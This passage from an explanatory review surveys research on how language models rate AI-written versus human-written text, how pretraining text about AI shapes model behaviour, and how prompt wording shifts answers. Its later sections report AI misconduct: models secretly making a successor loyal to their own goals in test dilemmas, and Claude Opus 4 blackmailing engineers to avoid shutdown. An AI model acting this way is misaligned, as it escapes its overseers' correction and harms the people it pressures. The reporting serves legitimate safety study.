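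Style probably explains much of the choice, and the researchers don't deny it. They tested whether the models responded to AI writing, not whether the models recognised it. They also leave open whether the models like something about AI prose itself or dislike signs of an author's nationality, class or gender that appear in some human writing but not in AI writing.

The order of the texts matters a great deal, but it cannot have created the preference. Some models tend to pick whichever text comes first. GPT-4 did so 73% of the time with films. Each pair therefore appeared in both orders, so a model that went only by position would choose the AI text exactly half the time. If a model decides a share *p* of pairs by position and chooses the AI text in a share *q* of the others, its overall rate is

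observed share = 0.5p + q(1 − p)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, the observed share is only 58%, so a strong preference looks weak. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the study's public data and found that position decided a median of 40% of items, ranging from 8% to 84% depending on the models involved. At that median, an observed share of 70% would mean the model chose the AI text 83% of the time when position didn't decide. The models' real preference was probably stronger than the table shows.

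### Do models prefer their own writing?

Self-preference is the tendency of a model to favour its own output over equally good output from other models. The 2024 preprint by Laurito and colleagues had the subtitle "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content", which could mean either that models favour AI text in general or that each favours its own. Żatuchin separated the two with the equation

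yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + γ[i = j]

where yᵢⱼ is the share of trials in which model *j* chose model *i*'s text over the human one, and μ is the overall average. The term aᵢ captures how much all the models like *i*'s writing, bⱼ captures how much *j* likes AI writing in general, and γ is the bonus for a model's own writing.

The self-preference bonus was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. Across all three it was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a true bonus of five points, so any self-preference was small compared with the models' shared taste. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer is relevant to its business. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024.

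Results for newer models are less uniform. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 ingredients for a story from a fixed list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated their own and one another's choices. Seven rated their own choices higher on average than other models' choices, but the models that favored their own choices most tended to be ones whose choices the other judges also rated highly. After the researchers adjusted for quality and each judge's strictness, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the bonus for a model's own choices was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

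Popov (2026) made a similar adjustment in *Same Text, Different Filename*, but used 90 complete texts by AI models. With no author named, GPT-6.1 Sol rated texts from its own family 0.34 points higher than expected on a ten-point scale, and Gemini 4 Argon rated its own 0.55 higher. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated its own 0.28 lower. Self-preference disappeared when the material contained none of the models' own prose, so it may depend on wording. Favouring one AI over another, like models' loyalty to their makers, is not a lean towards AI in general.

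### One text under six filenames

Popov's main experiment kept the text the same and changed only the filename. He used four pieces he had written without AI: an article on junior chess in Wales, a teaching assignment, a model exam answer on economics and part of a popular book. He gave each piece six filenames. One was just "Document", and the other five added that it was from Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Three models rated the quality of the writing from 0 to 10, and he repeated every combination 152 times, for a total of 10,944 ratings.

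Popov compared the three AI names with the average of the plain filename and "Sergey". An AI name changed the score by −0.09 for GPT-6.1 Sol, +0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and −0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude seems to score work higher when it carries an AI name, but the comparison group mixes a human name with no name.

His other results let us separate them. Claude rated files from "Chen" 0.073 above the average of the plain and "Sergey" files, but 0.050 below the "Sergey" files alone. So the "Sergey" files scored 0.123 above that average, and 0.246 above the plain ones. The same calculation for each model gives the first three columns below. The last column comes from Popov's second experiment, in which he put AI and human names on the 90 AI-written texts.

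| Judge | AI names against no name | "Sergey" against no name | AI names against "Sergey" | AI against human names, AI-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | +0.12 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.16 | +0.09 | −0.25 | −0.13 |

Claude's +0.12 reflects a preference for a named author over an anonymous one, and Claude treated "Sergey" and the AI names alike. When the texts were AI-written, all three models rated AI names below human ones by about the same amount. In an earlier study that Chae and colleagues cite, judges ranked answers in a similar order, with those credited to an expert first, then a human, then a language model, and those of unknown origin last.

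These effects are 1% to 3% of the scale. They matter a little more than these percentages make it seem, because all the ratings in the first experiment fell within part of the scale, between 2.5 and 6.8.

### The part that stays and the part that varies

An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. Claude rated the teaching assignment 0.15 lower under an AI name, but the other three texts about 0.2 higher. Popov therefore divides a label's effect into two parts:

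effect of label *l* on document *d* = Pₗ + Dₗd

Pₗ is the persistent part, which is the same for every document, and Dₗd is the part specific to one document. The persistent share is the variance of P divided by the variance of both parts together. For Claude and the four human-written texts, the standard deviation was 0.11 for the persistent part and 0.22 for the other, so the share is

0.11² / (0.11² + 0.22²) = 0.20

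or 19% before rounding. It was 57% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 62% for Gemini 4 Argon. Four documents are too few for a firm estimate, and the 95% interval for Claude ran from 10% to 88%. But the 90 AI-written texts gave nearly the same shares (18%, 64% and 63%), with much narrower intervals.

The average effect of a label is a poor guide to how it will affect the rating of a single document. Asking the same model to rate the document again doesn't help, because both parts of the bias recur every time. Popov suggests that averaging the ratings of several different models may cancel some of the bias, but removing the name is simpler.

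The persistent share covers all the labels, including differences between human names, so a low share does not mean the penalty for AI names is erratic. In the second experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon rated AI names below human ones on all 30 topics, and Claude did so on 26.

The effect of a filename also depends on how the model receives the file. Popov had to put the filename in the prompt because the platform he used removed the names of uploaded files. In a small check with the exam answer, including the name "Claude" this way raised Claude's rating by 0.69. When he uploaded real files through Anthropic's own software, the name lowered the rating by 0.28.

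### From half a percent to 34 points

Haverals and Martin found a far larger label effect. They used thirty of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retell one story in different styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Thirteen models and 556 people then judged which version better matched the style. The table shows how often they picked GPT-4's.

| Labels | Models | People |
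|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Swapping the labels changed the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's by 13.7. All 13 models reacted more strongly than people did on average. The human label named Queneau, but his fame does not explain the effect. The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had a similar effect, as did "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human".

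Models were more likely to choose a text labeled as human even when it broke the exercise's rules. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them. Models chose that attempt 29% of the time when it was correctly labeled and 64% of the time when it was credited to a human. People chose it less often when it was credited to a human, 18% of the time compared with 39%, though only about thirty people saw each version. However, *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that information about the source biased people more than models when the task was to judge fallacies.

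At the other extreme, *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found that labelling a statement as an LLM's had almost no effect. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 AI-written statements on 24 political, social and health topics. Each model rated every statement under ten descriptions of its source, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Compared with giving no source, the label "LLM" lowered agreement by 0.85% for Mistral, 0.53% for DeepSeek Reasoner and 0.34% for Grok 2, and raised it by 0.60% for o3-mini. Naming "a person" as the source also lowered agreement slightly for the first three and raised it by 0.67% for o3-mini, so part of the change came from naming any source. Naming "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement by 6.18%, nearly twelve times as much as the "LLM" label did.

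The tasks explain at least some of the difference in size. Haverals and Martin forced a choice between two texts that the models found about equally good, so a slight bias could reverse the decision, and they changed the labels on both texts at once. Germani and Spitale's models already agreed with most statements at 90% or more, so a label could change little. Prejudice can also affect a judgment of whether a passage sounds authentically Cockney more than a judgment of a mainstream statement on public health.

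### How much of the work the AI did

A label such as "AI-authored" doesn't show whether a person checked the work. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) varied the disclosed roles of AI and humans in 150 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that requires authors to state how they used AI. They replaced only that statement, in up to nine versions. Some said the authors had used no AI, or had used it to polish the text, write code or help with the research. Another said an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the paper while the authors reviewed each step. The most extreme version said AI had done everything.

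Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews on the conference's 0–10 scale. Five were language models from Anthropic and Google, and the sixth, Jev, is a system that gives a probability for each possible rating instead of writing text. Ordinary assistance with polishing, code and research made no detectable difference. The changes ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points, and the 95% intervals rule out a penalty of more than 0.21.

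The next table shows the change from the "no AI" statement when the reviewers gave only a rating. For Jev, it uses the most probable rating.

| Reviewer | AI agent, authors checked each step | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | −0.11 | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.13 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.19 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −0.14 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.09 | −0.42 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.48 | −0.52 |

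Every reviewer significantly lowered its rating when AI had done everything. Only Jev, Sonnet and Argon did so significantly for the supervised agent. Writing a full review before rating the paper usually reduced the penalty, most of all for Gemini 3.8 Flash, where it fell from 4.12 points to 0.51.

Even a small penalty can get a paper rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings. They then changed the statement of one accepted paper at a time to say that an agent had done the work. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, this change got 8 to 18% of the accepted papers rejected, not counting those that a second review would have rejected anyway.

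A reviewer might have good reason to doubt experiments that an AI planned and ran, but the researchers reply that such doubt should lead the reviewer to check the evidence, which was identical in every version. They also acknowledge that, of their statements mentioning AI use, only the most extreme one does not say that the authors take responsibility for the content. Some of the penalty may be due to that omission.

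Peer review data can easily suggest a preference for AI work where there is none. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three conferences. Reviews written with AI help seemed to favour papers written with AI help. According to Leysen and colleagues, this pattern disappears after accounting for paper quality. Sharma and colleagues also found that reviews written entirely by AI give good and bad papers similar scores. A reviewer that scores weak papers generously, whoever wrote them, would look biased in favour of AI if more of the weak papers had AI help.

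### Which AI the label names

Labels that name different AIs can push ratings in opposite directions. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote ten blog posts and voted for the best when the posts were labelled correctly, labelled falsely or unlabelled. The name "Claude" tended to raise a post's score and "Gemini" to lower it, whichever model had written it. Claude gave its own posts 60% of its votes when they were labelled correctly, but 18% when they were labelled as Gemini's. Changing the labels moved votes by up to 50 percentage points, but ratings of qualities such as coherence by no more than 12. The study covered only ten topics and had no human label, so it doesn't show how models would rate work labelled as AI-written against work labelled as human-written.

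Chae and colleagues avoided brand names, telling their ten judges either that a set of story ingredients was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model". The first description raised the rating by 0.43 points out of seven compared with the second, and it made no difference whether the description was true. Compared with no label, "your own selection" significantly raised the ratings of eight judges, and "another language model" significantly lowered the ratings of eight. Both labels credit the work to an AI, so the lower ratings alone don't show a bias against AI. The effect also depended on the kind of judgement, since labelling research proposals as the judge's own raised ratings of novelty but lowered those of feasibility.

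### Liking the text and marking down the label

A model can prefer AI-written text and still penalise the AI label, because it responds to the wording and to the stated author separately. Haverals and Martin's second experiment shows both in the same group of models. Fourteen models compared Queneau's passages with versions by all fourteen. They chose the AI version 54.5% of the time without labels, 39.9% with correct labels and 65.7% with swapped ones. Converting each share to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, puts the influences on one scale:

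- no labels: +0.18
- correct labels: −0.41
- swapped labels: +0.65

Without labels, the models slightly prefer the AI text. Correct labels lower its log-odds of being chosen by 0.59, which is more than its lead, so the models then choose the human version more often. A drop of that size would not reverse the stronger preference for GPT-4's product descriptions, which models chose 89% of the time (+2.09 in log-odds). The log-odds would fall to +1.50, and the models would still choose the AI description 82% of the time. Laurito and colleagues didn't use labels, so it is unknown whether the label effect carries over from literature to shopping.

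*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) reports that people trusted health information written by a language model more than information written by humans, regardless of how it was labelled. But they also trusted information more when it was labelled as human-written than when it was labelled as AI-written.

The preference for unlabelled AI text is weak evidence of an attitude to AI, because the prompt doesn't mention AI. A model could choose the text for its fluency or familiar phrasing without identifying who wrote it. The preference would count as an attitude only if it depended on the model recognising the text as AI-written, which Laurito and colleagues did not test. Whatever its cause, the preference can still disadvantage people who write without AI.

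Label effects come closer, since only the stated author changes. But a general dislike of AI would not explain why the models in Chae and colleagues' study gave higher ratings to work described as their own, or why AI reviewers did not penalize AI help with code and research. Concern about quality or accountability fits these results better, as models may treat work that an AI did alone as worse, or less checked, than the same work by a person. Leysen and colleagues propose changing one part of the disclosure statement at a time. If the penalty disappeared when a person took responsibility for a paper written entirely by AI, the reviewers would have been penalizing the lack of a human check and not the use of AI.

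## What the training text says about AI and what models learn from it

A model's first associations with AI come from its pretraining text, which includes both negative and promotional writing about it. Many novels and films depict machines that turn on their makers, and safety researchers publish long warnings about real systems. Company websites, product launches and careers pages promote AI. If a model picked up the tone of the fiction and warnings, its answers about AI would be negative, whereas the tone of the promotional text would make them positive. Neither expectation fits all of models' answers, because they put AI first in lists of advice but also give a 10% chance of catastrophe.

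### How much of the text is about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model on text with almost no discussion of AI, so they removed every document that matched their lists of words. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

Not all of the flagged 9.3% of the text shows AI as a menace. Some terms were enough on their own to flag a document, including "Skynet" and "HAL 9000", two murderous computers from films, but also "OpenAI", "large language model" and "transformer", the usual design for language models. An article about electrical transformers might therefore be flagged too. Another rule flagged documents that contained both a word for an intelligent machine, such as "robot", and a word from lists of negative terms, such as "dangerous". The two words could be anywhere in the document, and "goals" counted as negative, so a report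 on a football match between robots would be flagged. This rule flagged more documents than any other. One of the removed documents is a news report on a public meeting about military AI, where people argued that AI could reduce civilian casualties.

The 9.3% figure also depends on the researchers' design of the lists, which were meant to catch all 230 sample documents about hostile AI and other non-human minds while removing less than 10% of the data. The figure is best treated as a rough upper limit on the share of text that is negative about AI in one collection of English web pages.

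### The tone of AI coverage

No one appears to have measured how favourably pretraining corpora describe AI, but news is easier to study. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) examined 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. All came from the same search, but only about two thirds were mainly about AI. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash stated the moral of each article and rated its tone.

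North American articles about AI stood out for cautionary morals, with keywords such as "skepticism", "risk" and "greed". But North American news was more negative overall. An article there had a 33.1% chance of being negative if it was about AI and a 40.8% chance if it wasn't. In the other regions, the chance was 12.8% to 14.7% for articles about AI and 14.9% to 24.5% for other articles, so AI articles were less likely to be negative in all four regions. When Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and elsewhere shrank from 15.1 to 5.0 percentage points.

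North American news about AI is more negative than AI news elsewhere but less negative than other North American news, so whether it seems wary of AI depends on what it is compared with. Language models produced these ratings. If they rate writing about AI too positively, the true difference between AI and other subjects would be smaller than the measured one.

Writing about AI in health is more positive. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, analysed 21,773 news articles, press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts about language models in health. The tone was generally positive and became more so between December 2022 and December 2024. When risks came up at all, they mostly concerned wrong information. Some of this optimism may have little to do with AI, because *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*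 (2025) reports that most news articles about science are positive.

Discussion of AI risk has grown quickly in business writing. According to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles related to AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) reports a similar rise in companies' annual reports, from 2.8% mentioning AI risk in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. In 2025, 45.2% of the reports mentioned adopting AI and 65.5% mentioned AI at all, so at least 20.9% must have mentioned both adoption and risk. Promotion and warning therefore often appear in the same document. A model trained on 2020 text would have had far fewer such warnings to learn from than one trained on 2025 text.

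There seem to be no comparable counts for fiction and safety writing. Marks and colleagues name HAL 9000 and the Terminator as "concerning baggage" for any character who is an AI, but famous examples don't show how common hostile machines are in the training text as a whole.

### Four models trained on different text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether the tone of training text about AI changes what a model does. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens each. Of the four main models, one was trained on unfiltered text and another on text with nearly all mention of AI removed. Each of the other two was trained on the unfiltered text plus a large set of AI-written documents, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs misbehaved in one set and behaved well in the other. The documents were written as research papers, news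 articles, lectures and science fiction.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The second choice counts as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. For 2,671 of the dilemmas, the added documents described AIs in similar situations, with nearly 2,800 documents per dilemma in each set. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect spread to other situations.

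| Text about AI | Misaligned choices, dilemmas with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The researchers call the harmful version of this effect self-fulfilling misalignment, a term from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. In this version, text that depicts AIs behaving badly leads a model to behave badly when it answers as an AI. The clearest result came from the documents about well-behaved AIs, which had a large effect that carried over to dilemmas they did not cover. The extra documents about misbehaving AIs raised the rate by only 6 points, and did not raise it at all on the other dilemmas.

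Random guessing would produce misaligned choices 50% of the time, so the rates of 45% and 51% may partly come from models that had no firm preference. The unfiltered model was also the most likely to choose by position, which pulls any score towards 50%, but this could explain only part of its difference from the filtered model. For position bias alone to raise a rate from 31% to 45%, a model that always favoured the first option when choosing by position would have to pick that option about 86% of the time overall. For most prompts, the models picked it between 40% and 60% of the time.

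Another model provides better evidence that bad examples do harm. It was trained on them only at the very end of pretraining, and it made misaligned choices 74% of the time on the dilemmas with matching documents and 68% on the others, well above chance.

### What survived post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all the models the same post-training, first on about two million conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. They gave the models the dilemmas again without a system prompt. The table covers the dilemmas that had matching documents.

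| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 35% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 31% |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misbehaving AIs added at the end | 74% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AIs added at the end | 1% | 15% |

The benefit of the documents about well-behaved AIs mostly persisted after post-training. But the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs throughout pretraining behaved better than the unfiltered one, the opposite of what self-fulfilling misalignment predicts. The researchers suggest that seeing many early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. The model given such examples only at the end of pretraining still behaved worse than the unfiltered one, although it saw about a tenth as many, so timing seems to matter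 more than amount.

Chance could also have affected the results, since the researchers had the resources for only one training run for each mixture of text. The ranges they report reflect changes in the wording of the prompt, not differences between training runs.

Adding the system prompt "You are an AI assistant" after post-training raised the unfiltered model's rate from 35% to 41% but left the filtered model's at 31%. This fits the idea that the unfiltered model had learned to associate AIs with worse behaviour. However, the same prompt lowered the rate for Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, from 44% to 30%, so telling a model it is an AI does not always make it behave worse.

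A model can behave well without special documents in pretraining. OLMo 3 7B, an open model of similar size, made misaligned choices 15% of the time, close to the 13% of the best model in the table. Its developers used a fuller version of the same post-training.

### Stories about AI and Claude's blackmail

Anthropic offers a similar explanation for one of its models' failures. In tests with invented scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers in up to 96% of trials to avoid being shut down. Euronews (2026) quotes the company as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil". In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction.

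They give several reasons to suspect that the misbehaviour came from pretraining. Post-training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats, not tasks in which the model could take actions, and when Anthropic repeated a smaller version of it, the misbehaviour fell only slightly. So post-training had failed to remove the behaviour but did not seem to have caused it. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the model had learned one pattern of behaviour for Claude and a worse one for AIs in general.

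Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on invented stories about AIs that behave admirably. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but misbehaviour still fell. In a larger experiment, which Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* also summarises, training on both such stories and documents about Claude's guiding principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Good stories can improve behaviour whatever made it bad, so this doesn't show that science fiction caused the bad behaviour. Removing the science fiction and retraining would be a more direct test. Tice and colleagues' filter removed science fiction along with safety essays, AI news and technical writing, so their experiment cannot show which of these mattered.

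The two teams also disagree about how well stories work. Tice and colleagues tried fiction about kind AIs, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and found it much less effective than documents about AIs facing serious dilemmas. They suggest this is because much of a story's text is plot and scenery, or because their small models could not apply lessons from gentle stories to high-stakes choices. Claude models are much more capable, which might explain why stories helped them more.

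### Three lessons that text can teach

All these experiments measure how a model acts when it plays an AI. None of them measures whether it speaks well of AI. A text can teach at least three different things:

- How AIs behave. In a novel, a ship's computer might lock out the crew.
- Whether AI is good for the world. An editorial might argue that AI will cure diseases or destroy jobs.
- Whether AI is a promising field. A careers page might list machine learning engineers among the best-paid workers.

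The dilemmas test what a model has learned about AI behaviour. Questionnaires about AI mainly concern its value to the world, while career lists and salary estimates concern its prospects as a field. A risk estimate depends on expectations about how AIs will behave and how much harm they could do.

A single document can teach all three, and some may favor AI while others do not. A safety essay may warn that AIs will deceive people and could end humanity, while also presenting AI as the most important technology of the century. Warnings can also lead models to bring up AI more often when giving advice, because they add mentions of AI to the training text.

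Behaving well also doesn't imply a high opinion of AI. Many of the documents about well-behaved AIs describe an AI that considers a harmful act and then rejects it. A model could learn from them to behave well, but also learn that AIs are dangerous enough to need watching. Conversely, a model that has learned to play a power-hungry AI might praise AI warmly, because people who trust AI would give it more power.

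The documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment may not have affected the models' opinions at all. The researchers also gave the models a personality test covering traits such as openness and agreeableness, found little difference between the models, and concluded that the documents may have had a fairly narrow effect. The models are public, so others could test their opinions of AI, but no one appears to have published results.

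### How one corpus can teach menace and promise

A model's predictions depend on the text so far, so it can express different views of AI in different contexts rather than one average of everything in its training text. Questions about careers and questions about extinction each draw on patterns from writing about that subject.

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 documents about AI. Of these, 800 are about jobs, shares and products, and 80% of them are favourable. The other 200 are about long-term dangers, and only 10% are favourable. The favourable share of the whole corpus is

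(800 × 0.80 + 200 × 0.10) / 1,000 = 0.66

A model that learned a single average would give favourable answers about AI 66% of the time on any subject. A model that learned the pattern for each subject would give them 80% of the time on careers and 10% of the time on catastrophe. The same model would therefore look keen on AI in a study about careers and wary of it in a study about catastrophe.

Real writing does vary by subject in roughly this way. In the North American articles Piper and Pearman studied, coverage of AI was most negative on politics and also negative on media, entertainment and law. It was generally more positive on finance, retail, health care and computer chips. A question about where to invest resembles the second group more than the first. People's attitudes vary by subject too. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies,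 describes more support for AI in uses such as medical diagnosis and more scepticism in security and surveillance.

The kind of AI may also matter. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's observation that pretraining text appears far more negative about superhuman AIs than about present ones. A question about human extinction brings to mind a superhuman machine, while one about the best degree suggests a job with today's tools. Writers also disagree about the same subject. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied millions of newspaper articles and social media posts, interviewed AI professionals, and identified whether to slow down or speed up AI development as a central dispute.

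This account fits the conflicting results, but it would also fit many other results, because almost any answer resembles some part of a large enough corpus. To test it, researchers would have to measure the relevant text before looking at the models' answers, such as by counting how often AI ranks first in lists of the best careers in an open corpus. The models' estimates of catastrophe may partly reflect published expert polls, which would be a simpler explanation.

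### Tracing opinions to training text

Two experiments show that training on documents can change a model's stated beliefs, though neither tests opinions of AI itself. *Social Priors* (2026) describes models trained on documents about the people who use AI assistants. The models' stated beliefs about users' intentions moved in the direction of the documents, even when hostile descriptions made up only 1% of the training tokens. The differences remained after a system message told the models that their training had contained false information. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports shifts of 14 to 23 points in six models on types of question not used in training, even though the training text never stated the beliefs outright.

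The closest work on ordinary pretraining text concerns politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three families of open models. They used a language model to classify each document as supporting or opposing eight policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter immigration rules, and scored the data on each policy with

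stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

If 300 documents support a policy and 100 oppose it, the stance is +0.5. Researchers then asked the models to agree or disagree with 239 political statements, collecting 2,160 answers to each by varying the wording and repeating every prompt. Models tended to favour the policies that their training text favoured, with an average correlation of 0.88 between the stances of the models and their training data, where 1 would be a perfect match.

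The seven correlations are weaker evidence of causation than they appear. Each rests on only eight policies, and one of the seven was not statistically significant. The stances of the four pretraining datasets also had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model's opinions would probably match a dataset it had never trained on almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they have not shown that changing the data would change the opinions. None of the eight policies concerned AI, but the same method would work for a statement such as "AI does more good than harm".

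### Base models and their post-trained versions

A base model has been through pretraining but not post-training, so comparing it with its finished version should show which stage an opinion comes from. Ceron and colleagues did this for OLMo 3, whose developers publish the data and a copy of the model for each stage. The base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, though often more weakly. The text for the first stage of post-training contained less politics than the pretraining text, but its stance was stronger on five of the eight policies studied. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened existing political opinions.

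Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced statements about consciousness through the training of two families of small models. The standard denial, in which a model says that it is an AI and has no feelings, was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example conversations used for post-training. Those conversations contained about 0.6 billion tokens, equal to 0.015% of the 4 trillion in pretraining, yet after training on them the models spoke as AIs by default. Later training on preferred answers suppressed most of their remaining claims to be conscious.

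Training of this kind can also affect answers on other subjects. Šekrst cites work by Kim and colleagues in which safety training made models less likely to attribute minds to animals as well as to themselves. A developer who trains a model to be modest about itself might likewise unintentionally change what it says about AI in general.

No published study appears to compare base models with their post-trained versions on whether AI is good for the world, how dangerous it is or whether it is a good career. It is hard to predict which pattern the answers would follow. The pretraining text contains long arguments about AI, as it does about immigration. But a question about AI is also a question about the assistant itself, so its answer may come from post-training.

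Such a comparison would have to separate a change of opinion from a change of format. Base models often fail to follow instructions, so their opinions can look weak just because many of their answers are unusable. Format also affects finished models. Šekrst found that without the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, they mostly went back to describing themselves the way base models do. The markers affected the answers more than any rewording of the question did.

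## How wording, persona and conversation change the answer

A trained model can give different answers about AI depending on how someone phrases the question, what role the model plays and what the user seems to believe. Researchers have measured most of these effects on political, legal or personal questions, and only a few on questions about AI.

The four prompts below all concern whether AI will be good for people. They are an illustration, not data.

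| Prompt | Likely pull on the answer |
|---|---|
| "How will AI improve people's lives over the next 20 years?" | Towards benefits, which the question takes for granted |
| "What harm could AI do to people over the next 20 years?" | Towards dangers, for the same reason |
| "Will AI do more good than harm over the next 20 years? Answer only yes or no." | Towards one side, even if the model would otherwise give a balanced answer |
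| "I'm sure AI will do more harm than good over the next 20 years. What do you think?" | Towards the user's opinion |

A model with no lean could give a glowing answer to a prompt that asks only about AI's benefits and a gloomy one to a prompt that asks only about its harms. A lean that belongs to the model should remain when researchers average over opposite wordings, while one created by a single wording should disappear or reverse when the wording changes.

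### Forced choices and free answers

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, gave ten models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 political statements and four possible answers to each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. When the prompt listed these options but did not require a choice, three of the four GPT models never picked one, and even the model that picked most often did so for only 76% of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the replies that did not pick an option. Of these, 95 stressed that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 gave arguments for both sides.

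Most earlier studies had forced the models to choose, so the researchers tried this too. Their strongest prompt warned that if the model didn't choose, the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 mostly complied with these prompts, but GPT-4 hardly ever did.

Small changes of wording also changed the models' answers. When the researchers tried ten versions of the opening question, such as "What is your view" instead of "What is your opinion", Mistral 7B gave contradictory answers to 14 of the 62 statements and GPT-3.5 to 23. Both models still stayed on the left and libertarian side of the test in every version, although the wording moved each of them by about three points on scales that run from −10 to 10. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites similar evidence that models' political leanings keep their direction from one questionnaire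 to another. A model's answer to a single question about AI could therefore depend on the wording, even if its average over many questions leans the same way regardless.

Real users often ask chatbots for help with writing but rarely give them questionnaires. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined real requests, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. They gave eight models from 2024 a thousand requests per issue, collected five replies to each, and had a language model label every text on a scale from purely favourable to purely unfavourable. For GPT-4o-mini, "the societal impact of AI" was among the five issues with the most consistently neutral or balanced texts.

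The wording of the issue may have contributed to this result. The other four issues included "the ethics of genetic engineering" and "the impact of social media on society", and words such as "ethics" and "impact" invite a discussion of both sides. "The development of AI" might have produced texts more or less favorable to AI. Still, GPT-4o-mini treated AI much as it treated two other contested technologies, which is evidence against the view that it especially favored AI in this task. The eight models behaved so similarly across the 212 issues that the result probably holds for the other seven, though none of them is current.

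This balance contrasts with GPT-4's average of 4.12 out of 5 on Bojić and colleagues' questionnaire about AGI. A forced choice cannot fully explain the difference, because GPT-4 could have picked the neutral 3 every time. The models and topics also differed.

Users could still get one-sided texts by asking for them. GPT-4o-mini usually wrote favourably on 167 of the 212 issues when asked to write about the issue "being good", and unfavourably on 197 when asked to write about it "being bad". Part of the difference must come from the 25 issues that were crimes or hateful ideologies. These figures combine all the issues, but the models were hardest to steer away from their strongest default stances. A model should therefore be fairly easy to push either way on a subject where it is neutral by default, such as AI's impact.

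### Benefits and dangers

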